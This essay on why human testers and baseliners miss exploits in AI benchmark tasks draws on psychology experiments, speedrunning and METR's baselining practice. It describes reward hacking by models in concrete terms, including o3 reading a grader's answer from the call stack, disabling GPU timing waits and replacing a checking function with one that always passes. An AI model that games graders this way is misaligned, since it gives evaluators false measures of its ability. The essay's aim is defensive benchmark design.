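Many testers never notice an exploit, so they never have to decide whether to use it. Someone who knows what a task is for also knows roughly where to look, which makes them quick and competent but gives them little reason to look anywhere else.

The closest experiment to this situation is a short one in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). Thirty people played a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. They immediately took the princess for the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they had explored the space containing the rewards. A program that acted at random, also run 30 times, collected almost four times as much reward.

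The random program found the rewards by wandering where a player with a purpose had no reason to go, not by understanding the game better. The people who played CoastRunners may have missed the lagoon for the same reason. But the researchers give the princess game only a paragraph and don't report what they told the players. If the players thought reaching the princess was all that counted, they had no reason to explore. The result therefore shows what people assume about an unfamiliar game, not that they would overlook rewards they were trying to find.

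Most of the paper is about how much these assumptions help. In the main game, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers had 120 people play each version and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, without telling them the goal. With ordinary pictures, players took 1.8 minutes on average. When plain blocks of colour replaced the key, the door and the other objects, they took 4.3 minutes. When the researchers disguised everything that could help a player interpret the screen, the average rose to about 20 minutes. Players of that version died about 40 times, compared with three in the original, and visited nine times as many different positions. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

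These players explored widely, almost at random, because they had no idea where to go. They would have been more likely to find a hidden reward, but they would make poor pilot testers. Someone who took ten times as long over the sales task because he didn't know what a program was would tell the designer very little about her instruction. A programmer's knowledge makes him a useful tester, but it probably also keeps him from looking in the build folder.

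### How a working solution hides the others

People can also overlook an alternative because they already have a solution. Psychologists call this the set effect, or the Einstellung effect, and Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* includes a puzzle in which the goal is to measure 100 quarts with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 quarts once and 3 quarts twice. The same method solves the next few puzzles. In a later one, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 quarts, and the target is 20. The method still works, but it is easier to fill the 23-quart jar and pour off 3.

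Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80% of Luchins's participants did not use the easier method. Some may have noticed it but kept to the method they had practised because the experimenter seemed to want it, as Orne's good subjects would. But Luchins then set a puzzle that only the easier method could solve, such as getting 25 quarts from jars of 28, 76 and 3. Participants no longer had a reason to avoid the easier method, yet 64% still failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice puzzles. This result therefore reflects noticing (n in the formula) rather than willingness (u).

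Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice with one solution method made people do worse afterwards. If this applies to benchmarks, a baseliner on the tenth similar task in a row may be less likely to notice an exploit than one on the first.

Chess players practise standard winning sequences for years. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed players a position with two ways to win. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows. The other was less familiar but took three moves. The players had unlimited time and knew that they had to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them how many players would find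 the shorter one.

| Players | Found the shorter win with the familiar win available | Other experts' prediction | Found it without the familiar win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Grand Masters | 100% | not asked | not tested |
| 6 International Masters | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| 11 Masters | 18% | 74% | 100% |
| 11 Candidate Masters | 0% | 59% | 100% |

All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win, typically for less than ten seconds. Those who found it had looked for about as long as those who didn't. As the predictions show, the shorter win seems too obvious for a strong player to miss when you already know it. A designer who is sure her testers would have spotted an obvious exploit may be making the same mistake.

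The players sincerely looked for alternatives, but they didn't look very far. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* summarises a further experiment in which the same researchers tracked the eye movements of Candidate Masters. Players who said they were searching for a shorter win kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate, and none found the shorter win. The effect also lasted after the researchers removed the familiar win. Players who had just struggled with the first position needed 78 seconds to solve the second, while equally skilled players who hadn't seen the first needed 37.

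To save money, a designer might ask one programmer to repair the program and then look for another way to get the score. The programmer may believe he is searching but spend the time rereading the code that handles refunds. A second programmer who had never seen the repair might do better.

The set effect seems to occur mainly when the familiar solution is good enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. When the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually shifted their gaze elsewhere.

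Testers are therefore less likely to notice exploits in a well-made task. The designer has made sure the intended solution works, so a competent tester follows it, scores 1 and stops. The freelance programmer who has failed for five hours has more reason to look for another approach, but he may still not do so, since most of Luchins's participants stayed stuck after the method they had learned stopped working.

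### Seeing an object and missing its use

Functional fixedness is a related difficulty with objects rather than methods. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people have to attach a candle to a vertical surface using a box of tacks and a book of matches. The solution is to use the box as a support. When the box is full of tacks instead of empty, people take longer to think of this or never do, because a full box looks like a container.

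The set effect and functional fixedness would interfere with different parts of noticing an exploit. A programmer focused on the repair may never open the build folder, which resembles the set effect. Another may see the March totals in the folder but assume they are left over from building the container, as files in build folders usually are, and so miss that he could use them. This resembles functional fixedness. Programmers may make the same mistake with the checking script, because they are used to running tests and seldom think of editing them.

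*Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000) reports that six- and seven-year-olds are slower to use a box as a support after seeing it used as a container, while five-year-olds are not. This suggests that people become fixed on an object's usual function as they learn what things are for. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that a programmer treats a file the way Duncker's subjects treated a tack box.

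### What a helpful teacher leaves out

Instructions can also lead people to believe there is nothing else to find. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschool children a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling one of the tubes made it squeak, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube. An experimenter told some children, "This is how my toy works!" and made it squeak. Others saw her make it squeak as if by accident, saw her break off just after the demonstration because she had forgotten something, or saw no demonstration. She then invited all the children to work out how the toy worked.

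The children she had taught found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions, compared with between 1.15 and 1.3 in the other groups. They also tried fewer kinds of action and spent 68% of their playing time on the squeaker.

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that this was a sensible response to a helpful teacher. Let d be the demonstration and h a possible account of what the toy does. Bayes' theorem gives the learner's new belief:

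P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

The learner's estimate of P(d | h), the chance of seeing this demonstration if h is true, depends on who chose the demonstration. A teacher who knows the toy will choose the demonstration that best leads the learner to the truth. So if the toy also lit up, she would probably have shown the light.

Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks and that it does something else as well. She expects a teacher to show only the squeak every time if there is nothing else, but only one time in ten if there is. After the lesson, the chance of another function is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If someone sets off the squeak by accident, and would have been just as likely to do so with either kind of toy, the chance stays at 50%. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the researchers' own.)

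In a second experiment with 64 children, those who overheard the lesson given to another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 for children who had the lesson themselves. Those who overheard it given to an adult found 1.31. The researchers think children expect a teacher to tell another child, but not an adult, what they themselves would need to know. The researchers can't rule out that the children just paid less attention to a lesson for an adult.

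The designer's instruction for the sales task mentions the program and the sales file, so a tester may conclude that nothing else in the container matters. Grice's principle can lead him to think he shouldn't copy the totals, while the children's reasoning would lead him to think there are none to copy. That reasoning works when the designer knows everything important about her task, but she usually doesn't know about the exploit. She could tell testers that she put the container together in a hurry and isn't sure what is in it. She would then be like the experimenter who made the toy squeak by accident, and testers might look around more, although the experiments involved only young children.

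Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, found something similar with students. They made up a dataset of the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other showed a gorilla waving. One group of students was given three hypotheses to check, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and was also asked whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

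Among the 33 students in the analysis, the odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for those without hypotheses (P = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe these students as almost five times more likely to find it, but an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the probabilities. If 25% of the students with hypotheses had found it, the same odds ratio would mean that about 62% of the others did, two and a half times the rate. The sample is small, so the true effect could be much weaker or stronger.

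Many of the students with hypotheses missed the gorilla because they never plotted the data. They could answer the three questions without a plot, and the extra question about other conclusions evidently wasn't enough to prompt them to make one. Similarly, the programmer can finish the repair without listing the build folder.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that nobody can observe anything without hypotheses, and that hypotheses are the main source of discoveries. Yanai and Lercher (2021) replied that it often helps to analyse a rich dataset with an open mind as well as, or instead of, testing a particular idea. The designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the narrower of the experiment's two sets of instructions led to fewer discoveries. But Felin and colleagues' objection suggests that, instead of asking a tester to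 keep an open mind, she would do better to give him a different hypothesis, that someone can get the score without repairing the program.

### Testing what ought to work

A tester with a hypothesis can choose tests that would never prove it wrong. In Peter Wason's 1960 rule-discovery task, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule. They then propose other sets of three, and the experimenter says whether each one fits. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The real rule is any three increasing numbers, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, and these tests can't expose the error. To find it, the participant needs to try a set that the guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 17.

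Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended this behaviour in 1987. They called it a positive test strategy, meaning that people test cases where they expect the answer to be yes. The answer may still turn out to be no, so this isn't the same as avoiding bad news. They showed that positive tests are often the most efficient way to find an error when the property being tested for is rare.

The sales task illustrates both the defence and its limits. The designer hypothesises that her grader gives a 1 to working programs and to nothing else. If there are a million possible submissions, of which 100 work and 100 score 1, with 90 doing both, then ten working programs fail, perhaps because they print too many decimal places, and ten useless ones pass. A randomly chosen working program has a 10% chance of revealing a mistake in the grader, compared with about 0.001% for a randomly chosen useless one.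 A cooperative tester, who submits working programs, therefore finds about 10,000 times as many errors per attempt.

But a cooperative tester can find only working programs that are wrongly rejected. All ten exploits are useless programs that pass, and he never submits a useless program. However many cooperative testers the designer recruits, they will tell her about the decimal places and not about the exploits. Submitting random programs won't help either, although random behaviour did well in the small world of the princess game. She needs someone with an idea of which useless programs might pass, such as one that prints a stored list.

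People who test software also favour positive tests. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments on people with different levels of expertise. The testers tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. Greater expertise and a fuller specification reduced this tendency only partly. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found the same bias in every condition. Results from testers who talked aloud while working suggested that they drew their hypotheses from the specification.

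These participants were supposed to be testing the software. A pilot tester who is only supposed to complete a task has even less reason to try something that should fail. The results also suggest an easy remedy. If testers take their ideas from the specification, the designer could give them a list of submissions that should score 0, including a program that works only for March. Someone trying to write that program would need the March totals and might go looking for them. I expect this to help with the kinds of exploit on the list and do little for the rest.

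### From laboratory puzzles to benchmark tasks

The experiments directly measured several parts of this explanation. People with a working solution missed better ones even while looking for them, narrower instructions led children and students to explore less, and software testers concentrated on what the specification described. None of the experiments measured how often professionals notice a loophole in a benchmark task. Applying the findings to that case is an extrapolation, and the percentages from the chess and water-jar experiments can't be used as values of n.

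The puzzle experiments may overstate how often testers would miss an exploit. Researchers chose these puzzles because the familiar solution was likely to hide the other one, whereas nobody arranged the sales task to hide the March totals. In a second chess experiment with easier positions, 35% of the Candidate Masters' answers were the best move, and all of the experts found it on the easiest position. Some exploits are probably just as easy to notice. Testers also have more chances to find an exploit by accident in a real task. If the programmer searches the whole container for a shop's name to check its total by hand, the file of totals may come up in the results. *Einstellung defused* offers some support for this, reporting that people who solved the water-jar puzzles with real jars at a sink persisted with the long recipe less than people who solved them on paper.

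The percentages could also be too optimistic. The chess players knew they were looking for a shorter win, and everything they needed was on the board. A cooperative tester isn't looking for an exploit, and the exploit may be in a part of the container that the instruction never mentions. There is good evidence that knowing a task's purpose lowers n, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Does expertise help?

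Designers often want the best programmers they can find as testers, so it matters whether expertise widens or narrows the search. The chess results seem to show that it widens the search, since the Grand Masters all found the shorter win and the players below Candidate Master who tried the same position all missed it. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that people can avoid inflexibility by acquiring more expertise.

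Bilalić and colleagues also review evidence that expertise can hinder people. When researchers changed the deeper rules of bridge, experts had more trouble adapting than novices did, although they still played better. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse at a word-association test when their knowledge suggested wrong answers. In another study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of water in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found the opposite. Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies tested experts outside their own field, since a bridge champion, for example, is not yet an expert at bridge with new rules.

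I think that objection supports the opposite conclusion for benchmark testers. An excellent programmer is an expert at repairing programs, which is a different skill from getting a score without repairing them. His skill may help him see a better repair, such as the ten-line replacement, just as the strongest players saw the shorter mate. But it is much less clear that this skill will help him see that the leftover totals could serve as an answer.

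The Grand Masters succeeded without searching longer than the others. Bilalić and colleagues think these players knew the rarer pattern well enough for it to come to mind in a few seconds. If noticing exploits works the same way, the designer should look for someone who has seen many leaked answer files and editable graders, even if that person is slower at the repair. She could also teach her ordinary testers a few of the patterns by showing them exploits from earlier benchmarks before they start, but then they would no longer be testing the task as most baseliners do.

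## Exploits that people can see but cannot carry out

Suppose the designer shows her testers exploits from earlier benchmarks, and one tester spots a similar exploit in a new task. He is willing to use it but fails when he tries. The execution gap is the difference between knowing about an exploit and being able to carry it out with the time and tools the trial allows. In the formula, a wide gap means a low e.

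If e is zero, the exploit never appears in anyone's attempt, so the designer learns of it only if a tester tells her. Each tester's chance of revealing it falls to n × t. When nobody asks about exploits and nobody volunteers anything, that chance is zero, however many testers she recruits. If testers are asked, then with the earlier numbers (n = 0.2, t = 0.6), ten of them have about a 72% chance of revealing it, almost as high as for an exploit that most of them could carry out.

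A willing tester can fail to carry out an exploit because it requires too much precision, too many attempts, too much reading, unusual technical knowledge, or more patience than the exploit seems worth.

### Timing and precision

Video games help isolate the execution gap because people attempt the same tricks with and without tools. Speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, usually play live with a controller. Others build tool-assisted runs on an emulator, which is software that imitates a console. According to TASVideos, a site that publishes these runs, the two main tools are frame advance, which lets the player choose the buttons for one frame at a time, and save states, which let them go back and redo mistakes. The result is a file of button presses that plays back identically every time. It can include inputs that no hand could make, such as 30 presses of a button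 in a second, because the game still accepts them.

Save states help as much as slow motion does. Suppose a run needs twenty tricks in a row, and a player manages each one half the time. Playing live, the player will land all twenty about once in a million runs. With a save state before each trick, the player needs about 40 tries in total. Real runs take many more tries because their makers also redo sections to shave off fractions of a second. *HappyLee & Asumeh's Arcade Vs. Super Mario Bros. in 10:00.648* (HappyLee and Asumeh, 2026) lists 22,110 re-records, or returns to an earlier point, for a ten-minute run.

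On the original home version of Super Mario Bros., the best tool-assisted time is 4:54.265. That run follows the limits of a standard controller, so it never presses left and right together (PlayGround.ru, *В двух кадрах от абсолютного идеала*). The live record is now 4:54.299, two frames slower (GamesRadar+, *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record he's been chasing*, November 2026). The same player, Niftski, held the record in April 2021 with 4:54.948, about 41 frames slower than the tool-assisted time (*The 4:55 barrier broken in Super Mario Bros*, 2021). Players have already done every part of the game perfectly, but they have yet to do it all in one run, including a last stage where many inputs must each land on a single frame (GamesRadar+, *The "greatest speedrun accomplishment of all time" is in sight*).

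In 2018, HappyLee used tools to push Mario through the corner of a row of blocks in level 4-2, which saved three frames. The game checks whether a level is over only once every 21 frames, so saving three can let a player catch an earlier check. A player called Tole later played the level perfectly this way by hand, which Kotaku reports speedrunners had assumed nobody could do.

Speedrunners who had watched HappyLee's demonstration knew about the trick and had good reason to use it, at least until they found easier methods, so n and u were high for them, but e was close to zero. Tole's success is a reason not to call an exploit impossible for people. It doesn't make pilot testers much more likely to perform one, because they have an afternoon to practise rather than the years Niftski has had.

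### Hundreds of thousands of games of Q*bert

Other exploits turn up only after a huge number of tries. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Atari games with an evolution strategy. This method makes many copies of a neural network with small random changes, has each copy play the game, and blends the best performers into the starting point for the next round. Each round used 798 copies, so a thousand rounds would take about 800,000 games. A person playing one game every five minutes without stopping would need more than seven years to play that many.

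In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One agent finished the first level and then jumped between platforms seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* described the bug as previously unknown.

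If so, Q\*bert isn't a pure case of the execution gap, since players who had never heard of the bug could not have tried to use it. The agent made enough attempts that it needed neither to notice the bug nor to be skilled. But even the trained agent could not use the bug reliably. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network 30 times from slightly different starts, 22 of the runs scored low. Someone who tested the exploit with a single run would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

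### A grader that accepts one wrong answer in 10,000

Repeated guessing is a simpler way to benefit from many attempts. Suppose the answer to a task is a long number, but the grader compares only the last four digits. It also shows immediately whether an answer passed and allows unlimited tries. A random wrong answer then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing on each try.

If each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, a person who makes one guess a minute for eight hours has about a 5% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9999⁴⁸⁰). A script that makes ten guesses a second will probably succeed within twelve minutes, and the chance that all 288,000 of its guesses fail over eight hours is about 3 in 10 trillion.

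Now suppose the honest work is too hard for anyone to finish in a day, and thirty baseliners give up and guess instead. Their average score will be around 5%. The designer will correctly conclude that the task is very difficult, but she may also wrongly conclude that a score near 100% demonstrates great ability. The score available without doing the work is practically 100%, so her baseline understates it by 95 points. In practice the baseline would be even lower, because most baseliners would not spend the day guessing.

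She can't correct for this by working backwards from the baseline. The table shows what happens if the grader compares more digits.

| Digits compared | One person succeeds | At least one of 30 people succeeds | The script succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 13% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 7 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 3% |

If all thirty people score zero, the result fits the last three rows well and does not rule out the first, so the script could still succeed almost always or almost never. A baseline of 5% is no more informative. If the grader broke down in one session out of twenty and then passed everything, extra guesses would not help, and the script would also score 5%. To know the size of the gap, the designer has to know what the fault is and how many tries an agent can make.

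Some real graders accept wrong answers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a grader that gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases. It checked 13 circuit designs and 12 were enough, so a design with a proven counterexample passed.

The guesses can also be honest attempts to solve the problem, as they were for the language models in two 2024 papers. *Large Language Monkeys*, which drew as many as 10,000 answers per problem, warns that software tests can pass incorrect programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that this gets worse with more attempts, because models solve the easy problems within a few tries and later passes are more likely to be wrong programs.

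Capping submissions would fix the four-digit grader with less effort than human testing. With a cap of 20 tries, a person and a script would each have a 0.2% chance of guessing the four digits.

### Reading, technical knowledge and tedium

An exploit may also require more reading than a person can do. Bercovich points out that language models can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, whereas a person would need days. He is describing ordinary work, though, and it is hard to find a documented case of testers abandoning an exploit they had seen because it required too much reading. One reason may be that testers who know what to look for can search a million lines with a single command. They have to read the lines only if they don't know what to look for, and then their main difficulty is noticing the exploit.

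A lack of technical knowledge is a more plausible obstacle. In METR's graphics-processor task, o3 copied the grader's answer by using Python's call stack, which keeps track of functions that are waiting for another function to finish, along with their variables. The grader had called o3's function, which followed the call stack back and found the answer among the grader's variables. o3's code also tampered with the timing. A graphics processor works separately from the main program, so a fair timer has to wait for it to finish. o3's code switched off that waiting, which made its solution appear to run almost infinitely fast.

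Good programmers might suspect that their code could read the grader's data, because both run in the same program. To exploit this, they would have to know how to inspect the call stack, how the grader times the processor, and how to interfere with both without causing an error. Getting such details wrong can easily spoil an exploit. In a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the grader's checking function with one that always reported success, but the grader needed a function it could wait for, so o3 had to rewrite the replacement. METR also found that many of o3's attempts to cheat failed, so models too can see exploits that they fail to carry out.

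Tedious exploits are different because people could carry them out if they cared enough. In Q\*bert, another agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained jumped off the pyramid when an enemy was beside it, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points to win it back, and it repeated this over and over. It seems a patient player could do the same. In EZGames69's forum thread *Do you prefer watching speedruns with or without glitches?*, one member mentions a glitch in the game Half-Life 2 that takes about 50 saves and loads, and dislikes watching such techniques.

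The designer can count tedium as either a low u or a low e, as long as she doesn't count it twice. How she pays people affects whether they put up with it. A tester on an hourly rate loses no pay by repeating a dull step 50 times, but a baseliner with a bonus for speed will skip it if the honest repair is quicker.

### Cheats that work only for people

Some exploits, however, are easier for people to carry out than for models. METR notes that human baseliners can cheat in simpler ways than models can, such as by not starting their clocks on time, and that this happens on rare occasions. A person can also ask a colleague for help, which an agent in a sealed container can't do.

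If the programmer studies the sales task for ten minutes before he starts the clock, he records a forty-minute repair as thirty minutes. Since METR expresses a model's ability in human working time, baselines that are too short make models look less capable than they are. An agent that copies an answer looks more capable than it is, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

These simple cheats also complicate the comparison between people and models. Someone who can take ten minutes off their recorded time by starting the clock late has little reason to learn how to cheat using the call stack. METR suggests that baseliners might behave more like the models if they could cheat only in clever ways.

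Agents can also get stuck on things that people find easy. Bercovich describes GPT-5 opening a file in nano, a text editor that takes over the terminal screen, and then being unable to use it. A human tester could easily have carried out an exploit that involved working through an on-screen menu, but that agent could not have.

### Handing the exploit to a script or an agent

A tester who can't carry out an exploit, or isn't willing to cheat, can still describe it, and a script or an agent can do the rest. For the four-digit grader, the tester only has to report that the grader seems to ignore most of the number. The designer can then write the guessing loop in a few minutes and find that the exploitable score is close to 100%, which she could not have learned from thirty baseliners.

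The designer can often close a loophole as soon as she hears about it, without running the exploit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, draws on official test suites that anyone can read, so an agent could store the expected outputs. Its graders therefore also run altered versions of the tests, with outputs the agent has never seen. Its designers also attacked the graders with submissions built to earn points without doing the work. Running an exploit is most useful when the designer doubts that it would work, when a repair would take a lot of effort, or when she wants to check a repair she has already made.

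Having an agent carry out a tester's idea works well for exploits that are too fast, repetitive or dull for people, since the tester can describe them in a sentence. It helps less when the exploit requires technical knowledge. An agent can supply the details if the tester asks whether his code could read the grader's variables, but a tester who has never heard of the call stack may not think to ask. The designer can make up for this by giving the agent the grader's code and no human suggestion. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 26 engineering tasks, telling agents to maximise their scores without doing the intended work. This didn't catch every exploit, and in the evaluation that followed, Cole and colleagues had to change eight of 2,912 scores to zero because a deliberate exploit had reached the graded work.

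A failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence that an exploit doesn't work. The Q\*bert network succeeded in 8 runs out of 30, and at that rate three attempts would all fail about 39% of the time. A later model may also succeed where today's fails, so the designer should keep the tester's description of the exploit even if the first attempts fail.

An agent's success can mislead her too, if she blocks only the route it took. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) repaired tasks in which agents had reached protected information, such as reference solutions stored in a project's history. They found that a repair could stop the recorded exploit but leave the same information available by another route, so they replayed the old exploit and then ran fresh agents on the repaired task. After the final repairs, none of the fresh agents reached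 the information. In the sales task, deleting the March totals file from the build folder would stop a script that prints it, but the same numbers might still be in a log.

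## What human baseline studies record and leave out

Human baseline studies measure how well or how fast people do a task. Designers choose the instructions, pay and records for that purpose, and several of these choices make exploits less likely to come to light, even though skilled people spend hours on each task and often earn more if they succeed.

### How METR makes a baseline

METR's first time-horizon study, published in 2025, mainly used HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. To measure how long tasks take, METR pays people to attempt them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these baseliners average about five years of relevant experience but, like new employees, know little or nothing about the particular project.

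METR also makes its tasks self-contained and well specified, which is fair to people and agents. Both choices make the times easier to interpret, but they probably make exploits harder to notice. A programmer with complete instructions has little reason to look elsewhere, and a newcomer who opens the build folder won't know which files belong there.

Baseliners work in the same environment as the agents. On the RE-Bench tasks they could also use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out. This help makes people faster, which lowers a model's time horizon, but it also makes exploits harder to find. Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix a sales program and doesn't notice that the assistant has hard-coded the March totals instead of computing them. His attempt now contains an exploit, and a reviewer will find it only by reading the program or the assistant's log.

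*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an admittedly simplified account of METR's rules for baseliners. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, but baseliners could drop a task when they were making no progress, and had an incentive to do so. METR effectively ended most attempts at eight hours. The baseliners also worked under what the contributor calls "persistent scrutiny".

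Scrutiny makes METR more likely to recognise an exploit that a baseliner uses, which raises r in the formula. It also makes baseliners less likely to use one, which lowers u, because people who expect METR to catch them have a good reason not to cheat. This is good for a baseline, since METR wants honest times. It's less clear whether scrutiny makes baseliners more or less likely to reveal an exploit.

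### Attempts that don't count towards the average

METR calculated how long each task takes by averaging the times of successful attempts only. The HCAST contributor gives an example of how this can hide large differences between tasks. One task takes people 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every time in the range equally likely. If METR stops everyone at eight hours, the successful attempts at both tasks range from 1 to 8 hours and average 4.5, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The average leaves out the failed attempts, which would reveal the difference because 78% of people would finish the first task in time and only 7% the second.

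In the 2025 study, people made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 succeeded. The failed attempts, nearly half of the total, contributed no time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, or how long the horizon takes to double as new models come out, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

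Failed attempts could also reveal exploits. METR lets people who are stuck drop a task, so those most tempted by an exploit often leave before using it. Another baseliner might try to edit the checking script, break it and give up. If the study keeps only the times of successful attempts, its data won't distinguish this attempt from any other failure.

A successful exploit counts towards the average completion time and distorts it. Suppose three programmers repair the sales program in 35, 40 and 45 minutes, and a fourth prints the March totals after 4 minutes without repairing the program. All four score 1, and the average time falls from 40 minutes to 31. A reviewer who compared the times would probably examine the fourth attempt more closely, but the scores alone would give her no reason to. If the fourth programmer had worked honestly for 38 minutes before giving up and printing the totals,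 neither the score nor the time would look unusual.

### METR's one known case

METR tried its tasks on people and AI agents while designing them, partly to check that the instructions were clear and partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. Its June 2025 post on reward hacking mentions these trials and then describes how o3 cheated, so the trials had missed exploits that a later model found.

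METR contrasts o3 with METR's human baseliners, who had a financial incentive to get the best possible score and could have got it by cheating. METR knew of only one baseliner who had used the kind of reward hacking it saw in models, not counting simpler cheating such as occasionally starting the clock late.

This is fairly good evidence that paid professionals working under METR's conditions rarely attack the grader or copy a hidden answer. The exact rate is hard to estimate because METR doesn't give the number of attempts. If the single case came from the 558 attempts in the time-horizon study, the rate would be about 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to about 1%. That interval includes o3's overall rate of 0.7% on HCAST. However, o3 cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task.

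METR describes how it searched the models' runs for cheating, but it doesn't describe a similar search of the baseliners' work. A thorough search that found only one case of cheating would be much stronger evidence of the baseliners' honesty than one case that somebody happened to notice.

We can learn even less about the tasks from the observation. METR doesn't report how many loopholes the original trials caught, or whether people or agents caught them. It presumably fixed the ones it knew about, so they wouldn't show up in o3's results. What METR reports is consistent with human trials that were a great success, finding thirty exploits and missing three, and also with human trials that found none and contributed nothing to robustness.

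METR could learn more by going back to the tasks on which o3 found an exploit. People had already attempted at least some of these tasks, so METR could ask those baseliners whether they had noticed the same exploit, or check any recordings to see whether they had opened the scoring code. Some would have forgotten, but even rough answers would give an estimate of n for real tasks, which is otherwise hard to get.

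### Asking someone else to run through the task

METR also asked for testing when it offered to pay outside contributors for new tasks. METR's Beth Barnes explained that someone else had to run through each task to check that the instructions were unambiguous, that all the necessary resources were present, and that "there isn't an accidental shortcut".

An ordinary attempt at the task can cover the first two checks, but the third requires the tester to look for accidental shortcuts, because they won't obstruct an ordinary attempt. Barnes tells contributors that this is part of the job, but if a contributor just asks a friend to try the task, the friend may never hear about it.

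The pay could also discourage testers from revealing exploits. The HCAST contributor had to recruit and manage a playtester, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so the playtester's hours became METR's main evidence of how long it takes. The contributor was honest and trusted the playtester, but disliked an arrangement that rewarded exaggeration.

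Paying playtesters according to how long a task takes also rewards them for keeping quiet about shortcuts. A playtester who finds a twenty-minute solution to a ten-hour task may earn less if he reports it. An honest playtester would report it anyway, but it would be better to pay a fixed fee for the run and a bonus for any shortcut he reports.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts. Three of its items apply to reports that include a human baseline, and each has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit:

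- **Participants.** The report must give their number and qualifications. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators recruited them.
- **Results.** The report must include suitable summary statistics. For full credit, it must add a measure of uncertainty, justify the choice of statistics, and disclose any important differences between the human test and the AI test.
- **Conditions.** The report must give the time allowed and the resources available. For full credit, it must also describe what motivated participants, how long they typically spent on a question, and any problems, such as poor compliance with the instructions.

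Two further items apply when there is no human baseline. They ask for the reason and for another way to interpret the model's score.

None of the five items covers whether participants noticed or used a shortcut, or whether anyone questioned them afterwards. The closest item, on problems with compliance, would apply to a participant who broke the rules by using an exploit, if the evaluators knew about it, but not to one who saw the exploit and still completed the task as intended.

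McCaslin and colleagues are more concerned that people won't try hard enough. Half-hearted effort makes the human baseline too low, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In their invented example of a good report, 14 of 15 participants rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher in a survey after the test. Evaluators who already run such a survey could add a question about shortcuts with almost no extra work.

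STREAM's items on scoring and grading do address exploits, warning that multiple-choice questions can contain patterns that give away the answer and that lenient marking can reward guesswork. STREAM says evaluators should describe how they checked their marking scheme, but it doesn't suggest asking the human participants, who have spent hours with the questions, whether they noticed such patterns.

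The item on differences between the human and AI tests could also help. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench than on HCAST partly because it could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. If baseliners couldn't read it, their good behaviour is less informative, so a report should mention whether they could.

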